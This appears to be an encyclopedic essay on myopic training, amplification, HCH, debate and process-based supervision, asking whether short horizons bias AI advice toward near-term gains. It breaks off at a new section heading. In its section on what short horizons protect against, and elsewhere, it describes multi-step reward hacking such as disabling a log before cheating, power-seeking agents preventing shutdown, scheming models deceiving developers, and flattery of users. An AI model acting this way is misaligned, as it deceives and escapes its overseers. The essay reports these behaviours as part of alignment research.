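# Short-sighted training and long-range judgment in AI amplification and debate

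## How amplification, debate and short-sighted training work, and why horizons are kept short

Amplification, debate and myopic (short-sighted) training are proposals for supervising artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose work people cannot easily check. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, have developed them since the mid-2010s. In each, the training signal comes from the judgment of an overseer, which can be a person, a group or a human-plus-AI system. Each also keeps some time span short. A model may receive reward only for its next step, a person may have only minutes or hours to spend on a question, and the overseer may have to rate an action before anyone has seen its results.

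The underlying difficulty is finding a training signal. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. For tasks like setting economic policy or securing a large computer network, no program can produce the score and no single person can take in enough to judge the work. Developers could measure economic growth over several years, but a model learns very slowly from such delayed feedback. They therefore tend to use a quick proxy, such as users' reported satisfaction. A model trained hard on that proxy may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. The paper's examples of tasks beyond human judgment include long-term prediction and the design of a transit system, so distant consequences were part of the problem from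 early on.

### Reward and credit over time

In reinforcement learning, the system being trained, called the agent, takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Training then makes the actions that led to high reward more likely.

The training algorithm has to credit the actions that led to a reward, even when the reward comes much later. In Go, the reward comes at the end of the game, so a good opening move earns nothing when it is played. To credit that move for the win, the algorithm scores each action on its immediate reward plus the rewards the agent can expect afterwards. Designers often multiply later rewards by a discount factor between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps later counts for about 0.35.

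Myopic training amounts to setting the discount factor to zero, so an action is reinforced only by its own reward and not by anything that happens later. This training rule does not determine how far ahead the agent looks when it acts. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models learn to predict one fragment of text at a time and still produce coherent paragraphs. The overseer may also look far ahead, since the reward for a single step can include a forecast of how useful that step will be.

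### Iterated amplification

Christiano and colleagues build the missing training signal from answers to easier questions. A person, H, receives a question that is too hard to answer alone. H writes a sub-question, and a copy of the current model, X, answers it. After repeating this a fixed number of times, H uses the answers to answer the original question. Developers then train X to give H's answer without going through the sub-questions. The improved X becomes H's new assistant, and the process repeats.

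At first the model X answers at random, so the human H can answer only the questions H could answer without help. X learns to copy those simple answers. H can then handle slightly harder questions by splitting them into simple ones for X, and X learns to answer these harder questions too. The team of H and several copies of X remains slightly more capable than X alone, so X can keep learning from it. To save human time, the 2018 implementation also trains a second model to imitate how H chooses sub-questions and combines the answers, and this second model produces most of the training data.

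Ajeya Cotra's introduction to the method, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, uses the example of a personal assistant. The first model learns to do the job roughly as a human, H, would, but it works faster and can be copied many times. H then assigns one copy to the client's meeting schedule, another to lunch and another to the budget, and makes better decisions with their help than H could alone. Cotra calls training the next model to reproduce the results of this slow, expensive team "distillation".

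That next model can either copy the team or learn to produce whatever the team rates highly, with the team's judgment as its reward. Evan Hubinger's survey, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), calls the copying version imitative amplification. Christiano and colleagues used copying in their experiments but suspected that many important applications would need the reward version.

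Cotra argues that amplification works only if neither the delegation nor the distillation introduces aims that H does not share. A further assumption is that at least some people can solve arbitrarily hard problems by delegating, given enough assistants, memory and time. The early experiments did not test this assumption, because a hand-written program split the questions. They covered five algorithmic puzzles, one of which asks where an item ends up after up to 64 applications of the same shuffle. Such a question is easy to split, because 64 shuffles are 32 shuffles followed by 32 more. Amplification learned the puzzles almost as fast as ordinary training on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The paper reporting them states explicitly that the results leave open whether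 people can split interesting real-world tasks.

### HCH, the idealized tree

If the cycle of amplification went on indefinitely and every copy were perfect, the model would approximate a process that Paul Christiano (2018) describes in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a short post that first appeared in 2016. A person, Hugh, has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. So Hugh consults a copy of Hugh, who can consult a further copy, and so on. Christiano named the process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and offered it as the best way then available to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely.

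The commenter Vaniver gave a small example below the post. Hugh does not know how to prove a mathematical conjecture, but could with three lemmas, A, B and C. He sends each lemma to the machine as a separate question. On the second level, a copy of Hugh cannot prove A and asks for three smaller results, Aa, Ab and Ac. On the third level, a copy finds a proof of Aa and sends it up to the copy working on A, who combines it with the answers on Ab and Ac and sends the finished lemma up to the original Hugh.

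Each person in such a tree is a node. If each node asks three sub-questions, a tree with three levels has 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 nodes, and one with ten levels has 29,524. No node sees the whole tree. The copy that proves Aa need not know which conjecture the proof is for, and two distant branches may prove the same lemma without knowing it. A node can also fail and report that it made no progress.

The tree is useful only if the questions get smaller at each level. If every Hugh passes his question along unchanged, the chain never ends and nobody does any thinking. In the comments, Christiano accepted a related objection that if chains of questions never end, the definition no longer picks out a single set of answers, and some of the possible sets could be bad. HCH is an ideal, not something to build. It matters because it gives amplification a target, and researchers can ask which questions that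 target would answer well before they build anything.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a different way to extend what a limited judge can evaluate. Two AI systems receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser.

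"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a vacation. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans toward Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. All the possible points and counterpoints form a huge branching tree, and the debate follows only one path through it. If both debaters are strong, each steers toward the opponent's weakest point, so the outcome on that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, a novice who can only count the final score of a Go game can watch two masters play and tell which is probably better.

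Debate depends on the central claim of "AI Safety via Debate" that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper treats this as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Its first test used handwritten digits, and the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. When two debaters took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, the honest debater won 88.9 percent of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 percent. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not misreport one, so the judge could trust every statement.

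Theorists have since made the aim more precise. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a set of debate rules as successful if the answering system gets almost all questions right at every equilibrium of the game, where neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) formally analyzes debates between superintelligent systems, on the grounds that the 2018 proposal mentioned the underlying game without analyzing it.

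Debate is short-sighted in that the judge decides the winner before anyone acts on the answer, so later events don't affect the score. A debater can still learn to plan several turns ahead within the debate, because credit for a win passes back to earlier statements.

### What the short horizons protect against

The case for myopic training starts from reward hacking, where an agent earns high reward through behavior its designers would reject if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish multi-step reward hacking, which requires at least two steps, none of them sufficient alone. Suppose an agent switches off a log on Monday and on Tuesday cheats in a way the log would have exposed. Switching off the log earns no reward on Monday, but ordinary reinforcement learning gives that action credit for Tuesday's reward and so teaches the agent to switch off logs. Myopic training does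 not, even if no overseer notices what the log was for. Farquhar and colleagues state this as a theorem about incentives. Ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while myopic training limits that incentive to the present ones.

The same problem is more alarming when an agent seeks power. An agent that seized control of its own reward could collect the maximum at every step from then on. Its total reward would grow the longer it kept control, so *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that the best policy for such an agent includes making sure that people cannot switch it off. Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) adds that far-sighted agents seem more likely to hold on to power for a very long time, while a short-sighted one might give it up once it had served its purpose. These arguments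 are about what would maximize reward. A real training run may never find such a policy, though the possibility becomes more worrying as agents grow more capable.

Short steps are also easier to judge. In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper of the same short name, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah note that an agent has fewer ways to undermine its own evaluation with one action than with a long plan. Designers can also, they add, make each step small enough that it has little impact. They acknowledge that myopic training does not stop a chatbot from flattering its user, because the harm occurs within one reply. Such training also removes an incentive for long-range plans without ruling them out, they write, because an agent may have acquired long-range aims in some other way.

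The reasons for keeping each person's thinking short are different and concern the overseer. Someone who reflects for years, or in very artificial conditions, may end up with changed priorities or strange convictions that are hard to predict. A few hours at a desk are close enough to ordinary life that the result should be recognizably the same person's opinion. The other fear is that an input could corrupt the person. William Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, which pictures a person working on each task for between fifteen minutes and a day, describes inputs that could turn a node (one person working on one task) against the system, such as a misleading philosophical argument or blackmail. A corrupted node can pass the same input on to others, and a large tree has many nodes where corruption could start. If every node had an independent one-in-a-thousand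 chance of being corrupted, a tree of a thousand nodes would contain at least one corrupted node about 63 percent of the time.

A time limit seems a better guard against drift than against corruption, since a threat can fit in one sentence. Christiano therefore also considered limiting how much a node may read. Saunders reports Christiano's guess that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs, or about ten words of English, would probably be safe, while 10³⁰, or about 38 words, probably would not. Developers could hope to verify how the overseer responds across the smaller set. Keeping each judgment short also saves money, because human time is expensive and training requires a great many judgments.

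If the overseer rates each step on whether it makes sense in advance, no measure of results enters the training, so the agent cannot learn to choose steps that make such a measure look good. Ought, a research organization that has argued for this approach at length, calls it process-based supervision.

Ought also wants AI to help with forecasts that run over decades, such as the long-term effects of vaccines, and with policy and institutional planning. Many of the most important decisions matter mostly for their effects far in the future. Would a system's judgments give the next thirty years their proper weight if training never rewarded an agent for what happens in thirty years, no person in the tree thought for more than a day, and nobody waited to see how things turned out?

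## Four kinds of short horizon, and the argument that they bias judgment

Suppose a coastal city has to choose between building a sea wall and moving a low-lying district inland. The wall protects property, which is worth 100 units of benefit in the early years. It also encourages more building on low ground, and around year 50, when the sea rises too high for the wall, the city loses 300 units. Moving the district loses 60 units early on and gains 200 around year 50. These invented numbers already average over uncertainty about the sea and the city's growth, so the judge only has to decide how much weight to give the late effects.

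| Annual discount rate | Weight on year 50 | Sea wall | Moving inland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | −200 | +140 |
| 1% | 0.61 | −82 | +62 |
| 2.3% | 0.32 | +4 | +4 |
| 5% | 0.09 | +74 | −43 |
| Year 50 ignored | 0 | +100 | −60 |

At a discount rate of 5 percent, each year of delay divides a benefit's value by 1.05, so an effect in year 50 keeps 1/1.05⁵⁰, or about 9 percent, of its value. The two plans tie when 100 − 300w = −60 + 200w, where w is the weight on year 50, so w = 0.32. A high discount rate, a forecast that stops at year 30, or a hurried planner who leaves out most of the late costs would push the weight below 0.32 and reverse the decision.

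### Four horizons

People use "short-sighted" for at least four different quantities, and a supervision method can keep one of them short without the others.

The *optimization horizon* is the number of steps of reward used to train an action. Ordinary training reinforces an action at step i according to rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ and so on, where r is the reward and γ is the discount factor. Myopic training uses only rᵢ, which Farquhar and colleagues count as a horizon of one. A step has no fixed length in years and could be one sentence of advice or a complete plan for the coast.

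The *evaluation horizon* is how far ahead the overseer looks when judging an action. If the overseer projects each plan for 30 years, a loss in year 50 does not affect the rating.

*Deliberation time* is how long any one node in the tree may think before it must answer.

*Time preference* is how much less the judge values a benefit because it comes later, even if it is certain to arrive. The discount rates in the table express this preference per year. The training discount factor γ also reduces the weight of later rewards, but it is part of the training algorithm rather than the judge's preferences, and it applies per step.

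Suppose a panel spends a year projecting both plans to year 100, counts every year equally, and then gives the model a single rating for its recommendation. Only the optimization horizon is short. Farquhar and colleagues allow for overseers like this, and suggest that approval could come from prediction markets or entire research projects. If the panel is instructed to consider only the first ten years, its evaluation horizon is short however long it deliberates, and it will choose the wall, by 100 to −60. This holds even if the developers use its final rating to train all hundred steps the model took to draw up the plan.

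An actuary with ten minutes and a good table of flood losses for the next century has very little time to deliberate, but can still give losses in year 50 their full weight and produce a rating used to train a long chain of actions. An economist might spend years on a model that covers three centuries and then discount its results at 5 percent. Every horizon is long in this case, but the steep time preference alone is enough to make the wall the preferred option.

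How long someone thinks about a preference is separate from how far ahead the preference reaches. Christiano calls agents "act-based" if they serve what their user wants done next, and Wei Dai's *List of Resolved Confusions About IDA* (iterated distillation and amplification) explains the term as "based on short-term preferences-on-reflection". A commenter there illustrates the phrase with AlphaZero, which plays chess by combining a neural network that proposes moves with a search through possible continuations. AlphaZero's long-term preference is to win. Its short-term preference is the move its network proposes immediately, and its short-term preference on reflection is the move it would choose after a very long search. The reflective preference still concerns a single move, but it takes the rest of the game into account. Similarly, "start buying land inland this year" can be a short-term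 preference that someone holds entirely because of what they expect in year 50.

### When a tilt counts as a bias

Judges can wrongly prefer the sea wall without being biased toward the near term. When late effects get full weight, moving inland is better by 340. Suppose each judge estimates that difference with a normally distributed random error of standard deviation 500. About one judge in four would then prefer the wall. If 100 judges make independent errors, the standard deviation of their average is only 50, and the average almost never favors the wall. Suppose instead that every judge gives late effects a quarter of their proper weight. The wall then scores +25 and the move −10, and averaging 100 such judges still favors the wall.

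*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) draws a related distinction mathematically, for agents that learn from a teacher's behavior. If supervision stops after H steps, the teacher's later behavior can't guide the learner. The paper calls the resulting worst-case risk "temporal supervision bias", and it never increases as H grows. A separate term for estimation error never decreases, because longer horizons expose the learner to a wider range of situations. Supervising the full task removes the bias but has the largest estimation term, so a shorter horizon sometimes gives the better guarantee. This bias has no built-in direction, unlike a tilt toward early benefits. The trade-off is still relevant to the city, because an overseer who declines to guess about year 50 avoids a very noisy forecast but gives year 50 a weight of zero.

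Calling a tilt a bias also requires a standard, and there are three natural candidates. One is a single person who thinks about the problem for years. Comparing a tree of short-lived nodes with that person would isolate the effect of dividing the thinking into short pieces. The comparison fits the proposal, since Alex Zhu's *Paul's Research Agenda FAQ* (2018) describes HCH as an attempt to capture what a person would think after an arbitrarily long time.

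Another candidate is outcome-based training on a quick proxy, which developers might use instead. For the city, the proxy could be flood damage and residents' satisfaction after five years, and the wall looks excellent on that measure. So a method could be too short-sighted by an ideal standard and still do better than this alternative.

The remaining candidate is the view the judge would reach on reflection, with ample time and information, and this seems the right standard for "bias". If a judge would endorse a 5 percent discount rate after careful thought, choosing the wall is not a mistake by the judge's own standard, though others may object to the rate. But if the judge would settle on 1 percent after careful thought and picks the wall after only an hour, the short deliberation has led to a near-term bias.

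### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting such a bias runs as follows. It is a reconstruction, put together from worries that people have mostly raised separately.

1. Short-sighted training yields systems that do not weigh the long run.
2. Brief deliberation drops long-run considerations first.
3. Decomposition, the splitting of a question into pieces, loses whatever belongs to no single piece.
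4. Nothing later in the process restores what was lost.

The conclusion is that amplification, debate and related methods will favor options whose benefits come early. The first three premises describe separate ways this bias could arise, so refuting one does not refute the others, but each supports the conclusion only if the fourth premise also holds.

The important word in premise 2 is "first". If a hurried planner forgot early and late effects equally often, their judgment would be worse but not biased in either direction. The premise becomes plausible if early effects are easier to bring to mind. The wall has a price and a list of protected streets, but the loss in year 50 depends on a chain of inferences about where people will build once they feel safe, and a planner with fifteen minutes may not finish that chain.

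Premise 3 has a known mechanism. Zhu describes an operator who wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of assistants proposes increasing views as a subgoal, and another group pursues views competently without knowing that the goal is revenue, perhaps by counting each view three times. Every assistant meant well, but dividing the task between them produced the error. In the city example, one node might estimate the wall's cost and another might estimate flood damage to the present buildings, but neither is assigned to consider that the wall will change where people build.

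Splitting a question by time period can also favor the early periods, because nobody is responsible for what the later ones will need. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) describes a task in which a model chooses items over seven periods from one shared budget. The base model looked for the best combination in each period separately, spent most of the budget early and scored 0. After training, the model worked out all seven selections together before committing to any, and scored 1. In another run, the base model recognized that a late item would be valuable but used up the budget before the item reached its peak. These runs are illustrative, so they don't show how common the failure is, and a different split of the same question might not have this effect.

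Small losses are enough for premise 4 if they accumulate. Suppose each layer of a tree passes on early effects in full but only 70 percent of the late ones. After three layers, the late effects keep 34 percent of their weight, and moving inland still scores slightly higher than the wall. After four layers, they keep 24 percent, and the wall scores higher, by 28 to −12. The person at the top sees only the two totals, which don't show that late effects have lost weight.

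Zhu accepts that long chains of delegation distort aims by default. Zhu reports Christiano's remedy, which is to train assistants to be extremely cautious about whether they are helping, so that they check with the overseer whenever they are unsure what the overseer would want. This could repair a loss that an assistant notices. It is less clear how it would help with a consideration that no one in the tree thought of, although the person at the top could always go on to ask what happens after year 30.

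### Does short-sighted training ignore the long run?

Premise 1 is true when the reward covers only immediate results. A model trained on the early effects of its recommendation gets +100 for recommending the wall and −60 for recommending moving, so it will learn to recommend walls.

*The Time Value of Evolution* (2026) measured a similar effect in an automated search, where a trained controller chooses how to modify the current candidate solution. Extending credit from one step to four raised the controller's validation score by 0.40, and extending it to eight raised it by 0.60, though the difference between four and eight steps was too uncertain to establish. The controller trained on immediate reward produced setbacks, meaning new candidates that scored below the best so far, 60 percent of the time, and the search later recovered from 40 percent of them. With credit for later steps, setbacks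 occurred 54 percent of the time and the search recovered from 48 percent of them. Those setbacks were deeper on average, but the improvement after recovery was about twice as large. Moving the district also means accepting a setback for a possible later gain, and training on immediate reward gives a system no reason to learn when that is worthwhile.

But if an overseer forecasts each plan's effects over the whole period and counts them at full weight, the overseer rates the wall −200 and moving +140. Myopic training on that single rating reinforces the recommendation to move. (Whether such approval is just an imagined reward, with the dangers of a real one, is disputed separately.) So a short optimization horizon removes year 50 from the training signal only if the evaluation horizon is short too.

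*Capability-Gated Planning* (2026) locates the limit in much the same place. It considers planners that select experiments by weighing what they can expect to observe within d steps against the cost. Some actions, such as building an instrument, reveal little within that window but are useful because they make later experiments possible. For every fixed d, an adversary can construct a chain of preparations one step too long for the planner, even though looking two steps further would solve that case. The result applies only to planners whose score gives no separate value to anything beyond d steps. It does not apply to a score that already favors acquiring capabilities for later use, and the paper notes that a language model's rating could be such a score.

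Short-sighted training therefore relies on whoever supplies the rating for foresight. Christiano says this explicitly in *Act based agents*, an essay on the website Arbital. Act-based agents serve a user's "short-term instrumental preferences", meaning preferences for a next step because of what it helps to achieve. A chess player may want to castle because it helps to win, and may want to win because of what winning will bring. The long-range aim is still present, but the user has to connect the next step to it. Christiano accepts that such agents "only have as much foresight as the user", and thinks this is part of why they are robust.

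A companion essay, *Approval directed agents*, describes an agent that estimates how highly its overseer, Hugh, would rate each action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating. An ideal agent might do better by choosing an action whose good consequences Hugh would welcome but could not have anticipated. The approval-directed agent has no incentive to choose such an action. In the sea wall example, an agent with an excellent model of the coast in year 50 would still recommend the wall if Hugh, after thinking at length, failed to foresee what the agent predicts. Christiano hopes to narrow the gap by giving users help from other AI systems and letting them take days to evaluate a decision that an AI made in seconds.

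The point about forecasts is also a problem for anyone who wants short training for the sake of safety. Joseph Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers training models to pursue long-term goals through either long episodes or "short episodes aimed at inducing long-term optimization." Carlsmith thinks both methods make models more likely to acquire goals that extend beyond training, which could motivate them to deceive their developers.

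### Yudkowsky and Hubinger on long-range reasoning

One of the more direct arguments about premise 1 took place in the comments on Evan Hubinger's post *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021). ("Prosaic" here means working within present-day machine learning.) Hubinger's plan begins by identifying a simple class of agents that could do everything people want from a powerful AI without having a reason to deceive. Hubinger thought the best candidate was a myopic agent, which cares only about its next action and not about that action's long-term consequences. "Myopic" here describes what the agent cares about, which is a stronger property than having a training signal one step long.

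Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of optimistic alignment plans, replied that this first step assumed away the hard part. A system powerful enough to matter would have to do something like design a nanosystem, a set of molecular machines whose operation has chosen effects hours or days later. Yudkowsky argued that this work is far-sighted even if the parts doing it are short-sighted, and that their short-sightedness matters no more than a transistor's lack of a model of the future. The commenter TekhneMakre restated this as a general rule that if an AI's plans succeed in having specifically chosen, far-reaching consequences, then the AI must have reasoned about far-reaching consequences. Yudkowsky endorsed that reading.

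The commenter TurnTrout later gave a reason to believe the law. If either of two roads to a store may be closed, someone who wants to be sure of getting there needs a plan that depends on which one is closed. A long, complicated plan may face many such obstacles, so to succeed reliably it must have some reasoning about them built in.

Hubinger agreed with the law but denied that it counted against the proposal. Hubinger had in mind an agent whose goal is to produce the action closest to what HCH would do. Such an agent may need to reason at great length about distant consequences to match HCH's answer, but it isn't trying to bring them about.

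The same holds for the training signal when a model learns by copying. Suppose a planner spends a year studying how the coast will change over three centuries and then writes "move the district". Training compares the model's answer with the planner's and adjusts the model to match it more closely. Nothing that happens after the model answers affects the adjustment, so the training is fully myopic, even though the planner was thinking centuries ahead.

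The commenter dxu, arguing for Yudkowsky's position without necessarily endorsing it, objected that power and long-range reasoning are deeply linked. A model trained to copy another system would either be short-sighted and too weak to reproduce the useful part of the original, or reproduce all of it, including the long-range reasoning, and be no safer than the original. Hubinger replied that safety should come from choosing something safe to copy, not from the copying itself, which is needed because HCH is far too inefficient to run. Richard Ngo then asked why a system trained to imitate HCH wouldn't acquire HCH's long-term goals, since it has to do the long-term planning anyway. Hubinger conceded that training on imitation alone would probably not produce the intended agent, and was relying on further steps to inspect and steer the model during training.

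The participants' disagreement about safety remains open, but their views on premise 1 are closer than they look. Yudkowsky's view implies that any system that can reliably carry out far-reaching plans reasons about the long run, however its developers trained it, and Hubinger's implies that a myopic system can do that reasoning too. Neither view supports the claim that one-step training must leave a capable system unable to reason about year 50.

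The only part of the premise that survives is dxu's first possibility, a weak copy. A model might learn the planner's typical phrasing and the easy early effects but not the long chain of reasoning behind the verdict. It would then answer familiar questions correctly but misjudge a new coastline, perhaps in favor of the wall. Assigning credit over a longer horizon would not obviously fix this, since the problem is the model's lack of ability.

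The ability to reason about year 50 also does not determine how much weight year 50 should get. A perfect copy of a judge who discounts at 5 percent will accurately predict the loss of 300 and still recommend the wall.

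## Judging the steps when results arrive too late

To train a model on the real results of coastal plans, a developer would have to wait about fifty years for the sea wall to fail, and would need many such results. In practice, the developer would use a five-year proxy, which favors the wall, so insisting on results can produce short-sighted advice. Step-by-step supervision avoids the wait because people can judge the reasoning behind a plan as soon as the model writes it.

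### Ought's argument

Writing for Ought in 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made this case. They described gathering outcome data for policy and for forecasts over decades as "somewhere between expensive and impossible". Developers can easily measure whether a video kept someone watching or a short conversation changed someone's mind. If AI improves mainly where feedback is quick, it will learn to predict consequences thirty minutes ahead much better than those thirty years ahead. Society would then have strong help from AI with persuasion but weak help with long-range decisions.

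They place training methods on a spectrum. At the outcome end, developers adjust every part of a system to raise one overall score. Their example is MuZero, a program that mastered Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules. One of its networks takes a state and an action and produces the next state, so it looks like a model of the world. But training adjusted all the networks together to earn reward, so this one doesn't have to represent the game in a way people can interpret.

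When people judge work mainly by its process, they trust the result because each step makes sense. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and its deployment plan well. Archeologists date early stone tools by the sediment around them, and date the sediment by the magnetic record in its iron-bearing minerals, but they can't check the result against the actual date the tools were made.

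Most systems fall between outcome-based and process-based training. A business adviser trained only on outcomes would learn from the returns on past trades, hires and product launches. One trained only on process would imitate decisions that look good to a supervisor in advance, after a thorough evaluation with AI tools. A mixed version would imitate those decisions but use an opaque predictor of long-term returns to choose among options that look equally good.

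Some outcome data exists for long-range decisions. For example, some cities built sea walls half a century ago, and a developer could train a model to predict how well they worked. But there are few such cases, a language model's training data may already include the outcomes, and sea conditions over the next fifty years will differ from those of the last fifty. The old records may be more useful to an overseer, who can ask whether a plan takes them into account.

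Ought's argument depends on solving what Stuhlmüller and Byun call the fundamental problem. Someone has to reduce the long task to short tasks that are meaningful on their own, so that people can demonstrate and rate each one. "Estimate how much housing went up behind comparable walls within twenty years" is one such task, because a reviewer can judge the estimate without seeing the rest of the plan. The argument assumes that every important part of a long-range question can be separated in this way, which may not be true.

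Stuhlmüller and Byun also expect constant pressure toward systems trained on outcomes. A developer who starts with a system of meaningful parts can almost always improve a chosen metric by tuning all the parts to it, but the parts then gradually lose their meaning. Computer vision and language processing both went this way. For long-range advice, the metric would have to be one that can be measured quickly, so this pressure could introduce a near-term bias into a system that began without one.

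### Auditing a step before it happens

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, favors a version that depends less on splitting up the task. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes reconstructed it after a long exchange with Karnofsky. The AI first thinks for a while without access to people or the live internet, though it may read a stored copy. It then proposes a step, such as sending a particular email. In a small share of cases, people examine the proposal before anyone carries it out, perhaps comparing it with alternatives. Their rating adjusts only the thinking the AI has done since its previous step.

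The training signal never depends on what happens after the AI acts on the world. So if the AI accidentally gained influence that helped its project, training would not reinforce the habit. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind later formalized much the same idea under the name MONA. The AI's thinking can last for hours and be unreadable, whereas Ought wants to keep unreadable computation small.

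This procedure has a very short optimization horizon, but its evaluation horizon is as long as the auditor's. Auditors rate a step partly by what they think it will lead to, so, as Byrnes points out, the AI has a reason to form expectations about the distant future. Byrnes considers this a danger, since an AI with such expectations may come to want particular futures. But it is encouraging for long-range judgment, provided the auditors look far enough ahead.

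Byrnes accepts that the procedure does its narrow job, but thinks it could make the AI much less capable, perhaps so much that it could not do anything significant. Suppose the AI is designing an airplane and proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. That may be an excellent idea, but an auditor who hasn't followed the design cannot tell. The auditor also has to do more than confirm that the proposal is sensible. Because the AI aims only at a high rating, the audit has to pick out the one useful proposal from perhaps a million that look much like it. In the extreme case, the auditor would have to redo much of the project.

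Actions that gather information are particularly hard to audit. If the AI proposes paying $225 for a laser safety standard because it is unsure about a legal limit, the auditor can't see whether it is really unsure. Training will therefore favor requests that seem informative to an auditor over requests that would resolve the AI's confusion. Audits would also tend to exclude actions that work for reasons people can't follow, like the Go program AlphaGo's famous move 37.

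These problems seem worse for long-range plans. A fifty-year plan for a coast accumulates more background than an auditor can absorb in a short audit, and much of the early work is finding things out. If audits reward whatever is easy to explain, they could favor the wall's early benefits even when the auditor cares about year 50.

Karnofsky expects the drawback to be smaller. He and Byrnes agree that longer audits with AI assistance would reduce it, and Karnofsky suggests that perhaps people should want to rule out actions that nobody understands. Byrnes also limits the objection to AI that learns roughly as a human brain does during its lifetime, and says it may not apply to language models.

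How much capability is lost by training through audits also depends on the alternative. An airplane designer could instead be trained on whether its airplanes fly. No developer can train a coastal planner on what happens in year 50, so the alternatives are to train it on five-year proxies, or on other tasks in the hope that the skill transfers. Some of the capability that Byrnes expects audits to sacrifice is therefore unavailable for this kind of question, with or without audits.

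### When checking is easier than planning

How much effort the audits take depends largely on whether people can recognize good steps that they could not have come up with. Carlsmith thinks they often can. In his example, someone doesn't know how to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year. An AI suggests a plan and then, as events unfold, a series of next steps. Its only goal is the reward for its latest suggestion, and it is not powerful enough to seize control of that reward. If the person can tell good suggestions from bad ones, the AI's best strategy is to suggest steps that lead to the billion dollars. An AI with no long-range goal can then provide long-range planning that the person could not have done alone.

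So a task can require long-range optimization without requiring an AI trained to pursue long-range goals. Carlsmith thinks that much safety research needs no such AI, because it consists of short experiments, code reviews and drafts of papers. People can take the distant future into account when they decide what to approve. Labs already do something similar when they train a model on short conversations to refuse help with building a bomb, since they want it to refuse even if the bomb would not go off for ten years.

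Carlsmith gives several reasons to remain pessimistic. Some essential tasks may be too hard even to check. Developers may lack the control to produce an AI that cares only about its next reward, and someone could fairly easily turn such an AI into a dangerous long-term optimizer. Training directly on long-range goals may also work better, and Carlsmith thinks people may well do it anyway.

In the billion-dollar example, the person's bank balance shows within two years whether they were good at recognizing promising steps. A planner who approves the sea wall won't find out for decades whether the decision was right. Checking is still easier than planning here, since it takes less insight to follow an argument about future building on low ground than to think of it. But the check is itself a forecast, and its errors stay hidden for just as long. Carlsmith notes that an AI that can talk its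 supervisor into approving bad plans will probably produce plans that look good but don't work, which is much less alarming than plans for a takeover. The sea wall is a plan of that kind, however, so the difference doesn't help the city.

### The second meaning of process supervision

During the same years, "process supervision" took on a different meaning in machine learning. Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers for mathematical word problems. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) extended the comparison to harder problems. A model wrote many solutions to each problem, and a second model, the verifier, chose the best. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) explains that the earlier kind of verifier learned to predict whether the final answer was right, which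 a program could check. For the new kind, people marked every step of the training solutions, and the verifier learned to predict their marks.

The step-trained verifier improved performance by about 8 percent, and its advantage grew with the number of solutions it chose from. OpenAI called this a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better, but left open whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

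This supports judging steps, since the verifier learned more from people's marks on the reasoning than from the final answers, even when the test was the final answer. But people can mark a line of algebra without forecasting anything, because it is already right or wrong when it is written, whereas the quality of a step in a coastal plan depends largely on what it leads to.

A later definition of process supervision is more precise and further from Ought's. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) defines it as giving the agent a separate reward for each step, where the rewards add up to the value of the outcome. The agent still learns to maximize the total.

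Suppose an agent advising the city can either start drafting its report or first commission a survey of the seabed. Drafting earns a reward of 0.6 and leads to a weak report that earns 0.2. Commissioning the survey earns 0.4 and leads to a better report that earns 0.6. An agent trained on the total reward learns to commission the survey, because that earns 1.0 rather than 0.8. An agent trained on each step's own reward learns to start drafting, unless the overseer's rating of the first step includes a forecast of how much the survey will improve the report.

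Even if people rate every step separately, training on the total of those ratings gives earlier steps credit for later ones, which brings back the danger of multi-step reward hacking. Step-by-step feedback protects against this as myopic training does only if the update for each step excludes the ratings of later steps.

Developers can also calculate step rewards from outcomes, without a human judging the reasoning. They have a model finish the same problem many times from a given point and count how often it succeeds. If it succeeds 40 percent of the time before a certain step and 70 percent of the time after it, the step's reward is 0.3. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding this difference leads to the same best behavior as rewarding the outcome, whereas rewarding the raw success rate after each step can fail to do so. This kind of process supervision needs many outcomes, so it doesn't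 work in the cases Ought's kind is meant for, where there are none.

### Learning from final results alone

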